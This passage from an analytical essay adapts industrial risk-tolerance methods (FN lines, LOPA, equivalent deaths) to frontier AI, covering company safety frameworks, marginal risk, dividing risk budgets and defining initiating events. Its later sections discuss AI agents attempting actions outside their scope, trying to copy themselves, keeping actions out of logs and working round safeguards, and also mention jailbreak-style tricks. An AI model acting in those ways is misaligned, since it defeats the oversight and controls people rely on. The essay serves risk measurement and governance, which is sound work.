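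Høj shows that two sites with the same score can have very different expected death tolls. If the line is 0.01 / N, a site with only one possible accident that just touches the line scores 1 and has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. A site whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to about 1,000 also scores 1, but its expected toll is 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as high. This line has the same constant as the British line with a = 1. HSE's withdrawn guidance put the upper boundary at a potential loss of life of 75,000, which matches Høj's higher figure if HSE was counting in millionths of a death per year.

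*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the proof of inconsistency, which uses two systems. If each system is just tolerable alone, both together should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. Suppose one system has an accident that kills 10 people 0.1 times a year, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. If the limit on accidents that kill at least N people is 1 / N a year, each system's highest ratio of frequency to limit is exactly 1. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people, against a combined limit of 2 / 10 = 0.2. That ratio, 0.55, is the highest on the combined curve, so the pair passes with almost half its allowance unused. Two such sites that each exceeded their limits by 80% would still pass if their owner assessed them as one.

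The rule can also rank options incoherently. Suppose a company can build plant A, which would kill 10 people 0.1 times a year, or plant B, which would kill 100 people 0.009 times a year. Against a limit of 1 / N, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, so B looks safer. But if the site already has a hazard that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year, the site scores 1.1 with A and 1.9 with B, so A looks safer. The existing hazard is the same in both cases, so it should not affect the choice.

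Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility, or average harm. The regulator decides how bad an accident with N deaths is, multiplies that value by the accident's frequency and adds up the results for all possible accidents. If the value is N, plant A scores 1 death a year and plant B scores 0.9, so B is better, and it remains better when the existing hazard adds 1 to both. If the regulator uses N² to give large accidents more weight, A scores 10 and B scores 90, so A is better with or without the existing hazard. The proposal therefore lets the regulator be risk-averse while removing the inconsistency.

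Users of FN lines can reply that the lines are only screening tools. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. It recognises the FN method's drawbacks but says the method has been helpful "in the absence of much else". Its inspectors used rough scores for societal risk to decide how detailed an operator's analysis should be, and the policy was not to force operators to reduce a risk on societal grounds alone. An inconsistent score does limited damage in that role, because the only effect is that some scrutiny goes to the wrong site. The reply is much weaker if an analyst uses a tolerable frequency from the line in LOPA, where it determines how many safeguards the site needs.

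Expected disutility also has a practical disadvantage. Its total can depend heavily on the frequency of the largest accidents, which is usually the least certain figure, and a single total does not show this dependence. An FN curve displays those accidents separately. An analyst could reasonably use the curve to see where the risk lies and expected disutility to compare the options.

### Putting deaths, money and disruption on one scale

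An FN line covers only deaths, but an attack on a power grid might kill few people and still cost billions. Koessler and colleagues note that a severity scale can instead use injuries, economic damage or an event such as a terrorist's acquisition of a biological weapon. The scale can consist of exact numbers, ranges or verbal categories. Anyone who wants a single limit for different kinds of harm must convert them to a common unit.

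The usual route is through money. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Dividing the other losses by this value turns them into equivalent deaths:

equivalent deaths = deaths + (financial loss + value of disruption) ÷ value per death

Suppose a cyberattack kills 20 people, does £330 million of damage and leaves 1.1 million people without power for three days. If each person's day without power is valued at £50, the disruption is worth £165 million. At £1.65 million per death, the total is 20 + 200 + 100 = 320 equivalent deaths. On the British line with a = 1, the limit is 0.01 / 320, or about 1 in 32,000 a year, compared with 1 in 2,000 for the deaths alone. Doubling the value per death reduces the total to 170 and relaxes the limit to 1 in 17,000. A higher value per death therefore makes the limit less strict, because the damage and disruption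 convert to fewer equivalent deaths.

Laws can contain an implicit exchange rate between casualties and money. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That implies about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured and gives a serious injury the same weight as a death.

Conversion assumes that people would tolerate a financial loss as often as the deaths it replaces, but the British line is not based on evidence of this. The two kinds of harm may also need different slopes. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), a consultancy paper, explains that analysts do not usually distinguish between ten pumps destroyed in one accident and ten destroyed separately, as long as the total loss is equally likely. Any further cost of losing them together, such as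 a halt in production, can go into the damage estimate. An analyst who adds such costs and also uses a = 2 to represent indirect consequences counts them twice.

People do not weigh even all deaths equally. HSE found no generally agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or for a death from a dreaded cause such as cancer. A total in equivalent deaths also does not show who bears the loss, which matters because an insurer can compensate the owner of a wrecked factory but not the people killed in it.

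Many companies avoid converting injuries into money. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for a research institute that opposes building superintelligent AI, describes how firms measure damage in money but sort injuries into categories, from first aid to death. The Dutch flood committee also kept its scales separate. It set one limit for the risk to an individual, one for societal risk and one based on economic costs, and applied the strictest. In TU Delft's example, the individual limit allows a flood once in 10,000 years. If the flood would kill 1,000 people, the societal limit is about 1 in 9 million a year, so the societal limit applies. The first two limits don't require a price for a death, but this approach can miss a scenario that falls just under all three.

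### When the harm is extinction

If the British line is extended to eight billion deaths, the limit with a = 1 is 0.01 / 8,000,000,000, or about 1 in a trillion a year. With a = 2, it is about 8 in 10²¹ a year. An event with a frequency of 1 in a trillion a year would have had less than a 2% chance of happening in the roughly 14 billion years since the universe began.

No record could confirm such a rate, and neither could a calculation, because the calculation might be wrong. Suppose an argument appears to show that an activity can't cause extinction. If there is a 1 in a million chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did, the overall risk is 1 in a billion a year, which is 800 times the limit.

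The simplest policy is to extend the line anyway. This preserves the reasoning behind a = 1, which limits a site's expected toll from any single accident to 0.01 deaths a year, however large the accident. But it applies a judgement about accidents with 50 deaths to a toll 160 million times larger. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, both of which are far more similar to an industrial accident than extinction is.

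A regulator could instead stop the limit from falling below a set frequency. TU Delft's general form includes cut-offs in both frequency and consequences, and the frequency cut-off could be, say, 1 in a million a year, HSE's broadly acceptable level for an individual. This would make the limit somewhat easier to test, but only by making it 800,000 times looser than the extended line for an event that would kill everyone.

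The Manhattan Project provides a precedent for a limit of roughly this size. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. According to the essay published by MIRI, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the probability was higher than 3 in 1,000,000. This was one man's limit for the whole project, so it is not directly comparable with a yearly rate. He also weighed the risk against the danger that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first. The physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the risk, and a limit this low is much less useful when nobody knows how to calculate the probability of the harm.

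Neither the extended line nor the cap distinguishes much between the death of everyone and the death of nearly everyone. With a = 1, extinction counts as only about 1% worse than an event that kills 99% of people, although the survivors of that event could rebuild. Counting future generations would separate the two. If extinction also prevented a trillion future lives, for example, the limit would fall to about 1 in 100 trillion a year. HSE found no agreed weight for irreversible effects on future generations, and the number of future people depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If that number were large enough, no activity with any conceivable chance of causing extinction could meet the limit.

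The remaining option is to prohibit the activity. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Applied literally, this would rule out far too much, since a critic can connect almost any new technology to some remote chance of extinction. Reliability engineers deal with this by considering only "credible" scenarios. In the essay's example from the oil and gas industry, these include an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike on the plant. Judging whether a scenario is credible sets a rough limit on probability, so a ban on extinction risks still needs someone to decide which ones are likely enough to count.

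British workplace bans are much more specific. The rules on lead in pottery allow only glazes that are "leadless" or "low solubility", and they define both terms, so an inspector can test a glaze without estimating how many potters it would poison. The ban was also relatively easy to justify because manufacturers had safer alternatives. A ban meant to prevent extinction would be easier to enforce if it named an activity or a property that inspectors could check, but its drafters would still have to judge which activities were dangerous enough to include.

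## Setting a limit for AI and dividing it

A tolerable frequency for a chemical plant has a fairly clear scope: the hazards on the site, over a year, under one operator. AI has no such boundary, so before choosing a number, a regulator or developer has to decide which harms count, whether to limit all the risk from AI or only what a new system adds, and whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole world.

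### Which harms count

Companies define severe harm for themselves, and their definitions can differ from the one in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. xAI's framework uses more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's uses a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A terrorist cyberattack that shut down a power grid, killed 500 people and did $5 billion of damage would be large enough for California's definition and xAI's but not for OpenAI's.

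The frameworks also differ in the causes they cover. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system, and most companies do not explain why they left others out. xAI sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind attaches no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), because it regards these thresholds as exploratory. Very few companies describe a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet, so a catastrophe could fall outside every definition.

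Setting a limit also requires deciding when AI counts as the cause of a harm. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but for" test, under which a model is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test alone is too broad, because a model's contribution can be necessary but tiny, such as translating one email. They suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, which would include an attack that someone planned with a model's help but exclude harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI.

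### A severity without a frequency

None of the twelve frameworks states a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. OpenAI's definition, for instance, describes the harm but sets no limit on its probability. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on how well they define a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

The scores deserve some caution. The assessors worked at SaferAI, a research organisation, and took their criteria from a scheme that some of them had helped to write, so a low score partly means that a company did not follow SaferAI's preferred method. The missing probabilities do not depend on the scoring, though. The assessment covers the 2025 versions of documents that companies revise, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found that developers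 mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer commits to further safeguards. The Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies signed, asked for thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but let each company define them by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

Capability thresholds are often vague as well. Many refer to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker without defining "meaningful". No framework sets a measurable standard for the safeguards on a released model, such as a filter that attackers get past in fewer than 1% of attempts. Such a standard would be the closest AI equivalent to a probability of failure on demand, which LOPA needs in order to calculate how often an initiating event would lead to harm.

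California law does not fill the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Its definition of catastrophic risk specifies a severity but no frequency, so a company can violate a tolerable frequency only if its own framework contains one.

The European Union's AI Act goes a little further, since it expects risk management for the most capable general-purpose models to consider both severity and probability. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, called for risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes these as categories of expected harm, each tied in advance to particular safeguards. It recommends numerical tiers where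 possible, but accepts tiers based on scenarios or capabilities where the numbers are too uncertain. A developer could therefore meet a requirement for tiers without committing to a yearly rate.

Koessler and colleagues think developers should keep capability thresholds but derive them from a limit on risk. The developer sets the limit, models the steps from a capability to a harm, and then finds the capability level at which the modelled risk would exceed the limit. Suppose terrorists make one serious attempt a year to build a certain biological weapon, and the limit on added risk is one additional successful attack in 10,000 years. An AI model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill at which the estimated increase exceeds that figure, given the safeguards in place.

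No trial with volunteers could measure a change this small directly, because it amounts to one extra success in 10,000 attempts. Converting a test score into a probability therefore depends on the risk model and expert judgement, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without settling them. An AI model that exceeded the limit might go to the company's board or a regulator, or face further tests. Koessler and colleagues also worry that companies would produce conveniently low estimates. They suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

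SaferAI's researchers want the risk tolerance to have more consequences. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, and that stating it makes it visible if the company later weakens it. They say a company that cannot meet the standard for its safeguards should pause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also mostly from SaferAI, describes a single system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with preset limits before certifying a release.

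Both groups want a stated limit and mainly disagree about how far to trust the estimate. If estimates are often wrong by a factor of 100, a strict rule will block some harmless models and pass some dangerous ones. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues have the better argument about strict rules. A company should still state its limit before seeing the estimate, because one that chooses its limit afterward can justify almost any release.

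### Total risk or added risk

For harms that already happen without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds. Criminals attacked hospital computers long before language models existed, so it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for all such attacks. For a new kind of harm, such as an AI system escaping human control, the marginal risk of AI as a whole is the total risk.

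They want the increase stated in absolute terms. A 5% rise in a cause that kills 100,000 people a year means 5,000 more deaths a year, while a 5% rise in one that kills ten means one more death every two years.

It is hard to decide what would exist without the system. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline includes existing AI models, it can rise with every release.

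Suppose that a certain attack has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year without AI, and that a new model passes if it raises the current rate by no more than 10%. The first model raises the rate to 1.1 in 100,000, and the second may add 10% of that. After 25 releases the rate is

0.00001 × 1.1²⁵ ≈ 0.00011 per year,

or almost eleven times the original, although every model passed. Against a fixed baseline of the world without AI, the second release would already have failed. A limit in absolute terms slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If each model may add 1 in 1,000,000 a year, 25 releases still raise the rate to 3.5 times the original.

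*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that comparing new models with earlier AI, rather than with people or other tools, can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

Marginal risk can also go uncounted when two developers release equally capable models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that attackers would otherwise have used the other's model, so each counts as adding no risk, although together they add the whole increase. Koessler and colleagues worry about a version of this in which every company behaves recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

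There is still a good argument for comparing models with each other. If attackers can already get the same help easily elsewhere, blocking one more source does little to stop them and burdens its legitimate users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters (weights) for anyone to download and run. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised tests for those at the same level and lighter measures for those well below. It also acknowledges that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm an open model could eventually cause.

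European transport regulators use a similar comparison, known by the French acronym GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works well for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk falls or stays the same. But people often keep using old AI models after a new one is released. GAMAB would keep the total risk constant only if developers withdrew a model for each one they released, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

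A comparison with existing models can help decide who is responsible for an increase, but it cannot limit the total. That requires setting a baseline at a particular date and capping the sum of all increases since then.

### Model, developer, year or world

Aviation limits failures per flight-hour, so the permitted number of accidents grows with the amount of flying. That is defensible because the benefits grow too. The AI equivalent might be a limit per conversation. A limit of 1 catastrophe in 10¹⁵ conversations would allow a service with a billion conversations a day one catastrophe about every 2,700 years. If use grew tenfold, it would allow one about every 270 years. Nobody could check the limit for an open-weight model, because nobody counts the conversations that people have with it on their own computers.

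A limit per model has a different weakness. If each model may add a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, 50 models may together add 1 in 20,000. It is also unclear whether an update, or a version that a customer has trained further, counts as a new model. A developer could get three allowances by selling three specialised systems instead of one general system.

Companies are easier to count, but a limit per company still lets the total grow as companies enter the market. Only a worldwide limit matches the risk people face. Caputo and colleagues observe that discussion of AI risk management tends to focus on each company's own process, while society accepts the risk from all of them together. A company cannot check by itself whether a worldwide limit is met, because it does not see its competitors' estimates. A public body would have to collect estimates made in the same way and add them up.

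Koessler and colleagues suggest assessing risk over 12 months, which fits the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A 12-month assessment would miss an attack in the third year that a model made possible in the first. One remedy is to estimate all the harm that a year's use of the model makes possible, whenever it occurs. The assessment should also begin before release, because a thief could steal the weights during training, and a company's own use of an unreleased model could cause harm.

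### Who may choose the number

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 AI experts from government, business, universities and civil society about thresholds for advanced AI, and 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports their average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
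| Outside bodies should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
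| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving the choice to companies. They agreed that a company should examine a model further if it exceeds a risk threshold (mean score 1.49), but their mean score was zero on whether risk thresholds should work as a strict rule for deployment. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. More than half of the experts invited did not take part.

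The argument against letting companies set the limit goes back to Chauncey Starr, who proposed inferring acceptable risk from people's behaviour. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite his view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and elected representatives and regulators then decide how much to tolerate. Starr did suggest figures for reactors, so on this view an expert may recommend a limit but not impose it.

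Khlaaf and Myers West go further and argue that AI companies are weakening limits that already exist. In established practice, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) shows that the system meets a limit set by someone else. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set the target itself. They also think nobody can assess a general-purpose model's safety in the abstract, because the tolerable risk depends on the application.

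This objection is strong when someone installs a language model in a weapon or a power plant. Those systems had limits before AI, and a developer's test of general ability is no substitute for meeting them. The objection is weaker against limits on misuse, because a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help is not operating a certified system, and there is no older limit for the company to weaken.

Others doubt that limits from older industries suit AI at all. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together experts from AI, nuclear power and aviation at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's summary, participants pointed out that the risks of frontier AI are hard to estimate because it keeps changing, has few recorded incidents and serves so many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

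Farmer proposed his curve when commercial nuclear reactors were still new, but American regulators took almost two more decades to adopt safety goals, and even those were not binding. This precedent supports starting the debate early, but it is much weaker support for relying on the resulting number straight away.

Caputo and colleagues would leave the level of acceptable risk to public deliberation and governments, with companies doing most of the technical assessment. Governments would also contribute to that assessment, because they know more than companies about groups that might attempt an attack. Companies need independent checks because the pressure to cut corners is greatest for the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk.

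Existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Whoever sets a limit for AI by copying another industry's must therefore choose among values that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

Maritime regulators have tried to derive a limit on deaths from an industry's benefits. They calculated the number of tolerated deaths per dollar of revenue in aviation, using revenue to measure benefits, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Suppose the ratio were one death per $10 billion of revenue and AI companies earned $200 billion a year. AI could then cause an average of 20 deaths a year, equivalent to one catastrophe with 1,000 deaths every 50 years, which few people would call tolerable. Koessler and colleagues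 add that revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it may leave out scientific advances.

### Dividing the total

Once there is a total, the arithmetic is the same as for Concorde. Take an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for all AI catastrophes that kill 1,000 or more people. The British line gives that figure for a single industrial site, so it is strict for a whole industry. With ten developers, each gets 1 in 1,000,000 a year. If each developer identifies ten scenarios, such as an attack with a particular pathogen or the sabotage of a power grid, each scenario gets

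0.00001 per year ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.0000001 per year,

or 1 in 10 million.

If every scenario stays within its share of the limit, the total stays within the limit too, because expected frequencies add up even when the scenarios are related. But the estimates may all be wrong for the same reason. For example, a new way of tricking models into answering forbidden questions might work on every developer's system. If it made all 100 scenarios ten times as likely, the total would rise to 1 in 10,000 a year.

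The equal shares are only a convenience. Suppose one of a developer's ten scenarios has a frequency of 4 in 10 million and would be very expensive to reduce, while the other nine total 5 in 10 million. Insisting on equal shares would be wasteful here, because the developer is within its overall limit of 10 in 10 million even though the expensive scenario is at four times its share.

Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches faced the same problem. The regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would now pass.

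Caputo and colleagues call the flexible version a risk budget. The company estimates how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, then chooses any combination that keeps the risk within the limit. This rewards companies that find cheaper safeguards, but relies on their estimates. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards whatever they cost. That is probably wiser for protecting weights against theft, because the developer's other controls no longer apply to a stolen model.

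A developer should not plan to use its whole share. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with a larger one where measurement is worse. If an estimate could be ten times too low, a scenario with a share of 1 in 10 million should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 100 million. The list of scenarios will also be incomplete. A developer that reserves 30% of its allowance for missed scenarios can give only 7 in 100 million to each of the ten known ones, before applying any buffer.

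Dividing the total among developers is harder because they compete. Equal shares would give a small company with a weak model far more than it needs, and shares based on the number of users would favour the companies that are already largest. A regulator could let developers trade their allowances, as governments do with pollution permits, but the trades would rely on uncertain estimates. A power station can measure its emissions, whereas an AI developer would be selling the gap between its limit and its estimated risk. If the seller's estimate is too low, the trade increases the total risk.

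### New developers and open-weight models

When an eleventh developer arrives, the regulator can give it the same share as the others, which raises the total by 10%. It can also divide the original total again, which lowers each share from 10 to about 9.1 in 10 million. The ten existing companies must then make their products safer because a competitor has arrived. Alternatively, the regulator can reserve some shares from the start. With twelve shares for ten companies, each gets about 8.3 in 10 million, and two newcomers can enter without changing anyone's share. A thirteenth company would have to buy a share or wait, which established companies would probably welcome.

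All of this assumes that one authority can bind every developer. If a company in another country adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, the world is at least five times over its limit, whatever other developers do. A national regulator would have to treat its share as a limit on the risk its own companies add, not as a cap on the risk to its citizens.

Dividing the limit works worst for open-weight models. When a company shuts down a model running on its own servers, the part of the limit that model used becomes available for the next one. An open model may keep using its part for as long as copies of it are in use. Suppose a developer has a share of 1 in 1,000,000 a year and releases one open model a year, each adding half that amount. The first two models use up the share, and the third exceeds it.

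If each new model does everything the last one did, only better, the developer could rightly reply that attackers will switch to it, so the models' risks cannot simply be added together. The reply fails if the developer makes the newest model safer than the old ones, because attackers can keep using the old ones.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects any rule that judges open releases only by how much they increase risk over earlier open releases. In the 2024 survey, experts from private companies tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42 on average), while the other experts tended to support them (0.52). A separate rule can be justified even if open models are no more dangerous than closed ones on the day of release. Either kind can become more dangerous when someone finds a better way to use it, but an open model's developer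 can't add safeguards to copies already in circulation or withdraw them, as a closed model's developer can. If a regulator expects later tools to double the risk from an open model, it should count the doubled risk against the developer's share of the limit before release.

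## Defining the initiating event, including deliberate attacks

Once a scenario has its share of a limit, the developer needs a rate to compare with that share, and must first decide which initiating event to count. Many fuel companies have defined this event badly, even for tanks they know well. For AI misuse, the definition can also determine whether anyone can estimate the rate.

### Four tests of a definition

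The British guidance on petrol tanks, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, defines an initiating event as a minimum combination of failures and conditions that can produce the harm. For use in a calculation, the event should also be observable, countable per unit of exposure and separate from the other listed events, and it should occur before the first protection layer acts.

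"The level gauge sticks during a fill" is observable because someone can measure the tank by hand and find the error. "The operator becomes careless" and "the model stops sharing its developer's goals" are not observable, and there is no agreed test for the latter.

A dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a toxin, fails the countability test because it has no yearly rate. The guidance has a separate category for such things, called enabling conditions, which are not failures but must be present for a failure to cause harm. A terrorist's request can cause harm only if the model is able to help, just as a stuck gauge can cause harm only while someone is filling the tank.

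Overlap is a problem because the analyst adds the rates together. One study that HSE reviewed in 2009 listed the failure of a level instrument (0.2 a year) separately from the failure of the tank-gauging system (0.5 a year). Such an instrument is often part of the gauging system, and then some failures count twice. Combining different events is also a problem. Several studies treated "incorrect line-up or changeover" as one event, although connecting the wrong tank and switching tanks wrongly are different tasks with different errors.

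### Moving the event along the sequence

The last test, that the event come before the first protection layer, causes the most arithmetic mistakes. In another study from HSE's review, a site received 14 shiploads of ethanol a year. The analyst considered what would happen if a ship carried more than its documents stated, and used these figures:

| Point in the sequence | Yearly rate | Safeguards left to count |
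|---|---|---|
| A ship delivers ethanol | 14 | Not yet a failure |
| The ship carries more than its documents state | 0.014 | Independent check of the cargo, operator watching the gauge, separate high-level alarm |
| The cargo check misses the excess | 0.000014 | Operator, alarm |
| The operator fails to notice the rising level | 0.0000014 | Alarm |

The initiating-event rate falls by a factor of 10,000 between the second row and the last, but the site is no safer. Every row leads to the same final frequency if the analyst counts each safeguard once. The study's analyst used the rate from the last row and then credited the operator again, as a protection layer that fails 19% of the time. HSE's reviewers suspected double counting. With a 19% failure probability for the alarm as well, the study's figures give 0.0000014 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 5 overflows in 100 million years. Starting from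 the third row gives about 5 in 10 million years, ten times as many.

An early event is therefore usually safer to use, because its rate already reflects fewer safeguards. A site is more likely to have records of later events, but those records reflect the safeguards that were working at the time. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, warn that an analyst who uses historical human-error data and then takes credit for precautions already reflected in it counts those precautions twice.

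Each event needs its own list of layers, because the event also disables any layer that relies on the part that failed. Under the British guidance, if a gauge fails, an analyst may not count an alarm that takes its reading from that gauge. If a valve will not close, an alarm is no use when the operator's only response is to close that valve. If someone sends petrol to the wrong tank, the gauge and valve both still work, so more layers may count, provided that the person who made the mistake isn't also the one watching the level.

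### What went wrong in the fuel-tank studies

The review for HSE covered 15 LOPA studies, seven of them in detail. The total initiating-event rate ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year, a factor of 50,000 for the same type of accident. HSE does not endorse any of these figures.

Some of the range reflects real differences between sites. The site with the lowest rate received 14 ethanol deliveries a year and the site with the highest received 192 petrol deliveries by rail and pipeline, but that is only a 14-fold difference in exposure. Part of the rest probably comes from where the analysts placed the initiating event in the accident sequence, because the study with the highest rate credited its protection layers with cutting the risk about 500-fold, compared with 11-fold in the study with the lowest rate. The two final estimates still differed by a factor of about 500.

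Human error dominated many of the initiating-event rates. The most common fault, found across all 15 studies, was taking values from the tables in IEC 61511 without adequate justification. Those tables only suggest ranges, and the true figure depends on the site. The reviewers preferred the studies that used a formal method, such as the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which adjusts a basic error rate for conditions that make mistakes more likely.

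None of the 15 studies explained how the initiating events were identified, so the reviewers could not tell whether any were missing. Several studies broke an event into steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, which produced very low rates. Only one tested how its conclusion would change with a different input. Even so, 11 recommended new or better automatic protection, which the reviewers thought sensible given the doubts about the numbers.

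British regulators then published the guidance on petrol tanks and asked the 50 sites it covered for new studies. Chambers and Pearson report that these repeated many of the old mistakes. In one study, a second operator measured the tank by hand to confirm the first operator's gauge reading. The analyst gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's human-factors specialists regard even 0.001 as very low for an operator, and two colleagues at the same site are likely to influence each other. If, for illustration, the second operator missed 1 in 10 of the first one's mistakes, the combined probability would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

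Other studies counted an alarm as protection even though it was on the gauge whose failure had started the sequence, or left out events that experience had shown to be among the most important. One engineer did not know where his company's error probabilities came from and remembered only that the company had always used them.

Analysts can easily make the mistake of treating the steps in an AI scenario as independent. Suppose a terrorist group must choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and release it, and an analyst gives each step a 1 in 10 chance of success. Multiplying these gives the attack a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But a group that manages the first step is probably more skilled than most. If its chance at each later step is 1 in 2, the attack's overall chance of success is 1 in 80.

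Chambers and Pearson think three to five initiating events are usually enough to analyse a Buncefield-type explosion, because investigators and engineers already know the main causes. AI developers don't have a comparable list of known causes.

### Candidate events for AI

For misuse, the earliest event a developer could observe is a person asking a model for help with an attack. The developer can search its logs for such requests and express their frequency per million conversations or per year. Refusals, filters and account bans all come later, so they may count as protection layers if they are independent of one another.

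A count of requests for help with an attack can't reliably distinguish intent, since a novelist and a poisoner may type the same question. It can also miss a careful attacker who divides a plan into harmless-looking questions. And it excludes requests to open-weight models that other people run, because the developer has no logs of them.

A developer can also count either messages or people. If the model wrongly answers 1% of forbidden requests, and each try is independent, someone who rephrases the question 50 times has a 39% chance of getting an answer. A developer that multiplies the number of people by the failure rate per message would therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 40. The better unit is a campaign, meaning everything one person or group does toward one attack.

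The initiating event could instead be the model giving harmful help. Testers can provoke this and grade the answers, so a developer can measure it before release. But refusals and filters have already failed by then, so the developer can count only later barriers, such as account monitoring or a laboratory supplier that checks its customers. The tests also yield a rate per request, which the developer must multiply by the number of real requests per year to get an annual rate. A count of harmful answers doesn't show whether the recipient wanted to hurt anyone or whether the answer told them anything they could not easily have found elsewhere.

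AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, need a different initiating event because they can cause harm that no person intended. A developer can count the times an agent attempts something outside its permitted scope and divide by the number of runs. This requires a written scope and a log but no guess about anyone's motives, and developers have begun to report such incidents. The initiating event should be the attempt, whether or not it succeeds, because a count of successes alone already includes the effect of access controls, and the analysis could not then credit them as a separate safeguard.

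This count gives equal weight to an agent that opens the wrong folder and one that tries to copy itself to another computer. It also depends on the scope the developer set, so a company could halve its rate by granting wider permissions. The count omits harm that an agent causes within its permissions and anything the agent keeps out of the log.

An agent may also respond to a safeguard by looking for a way round it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. Engineers can diagram a power grid and combine the known failure rates of its parts, but a neural network does not divide into such parts, and an AI system may find failure paths that nobody had listed. A capable agent resembles a human attacker more than a faulty gauge because it may try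 again after an action is blocked.

The campaign is in principle the best of these initiating events for misuse, though harmful answers are easier to measure. For agents, developers can already use attempted breaches of scope as the initiating event, provided that they sort the attempts by severity and keep the same definition of scope from one model to the next.

### Why attackers differ from faults

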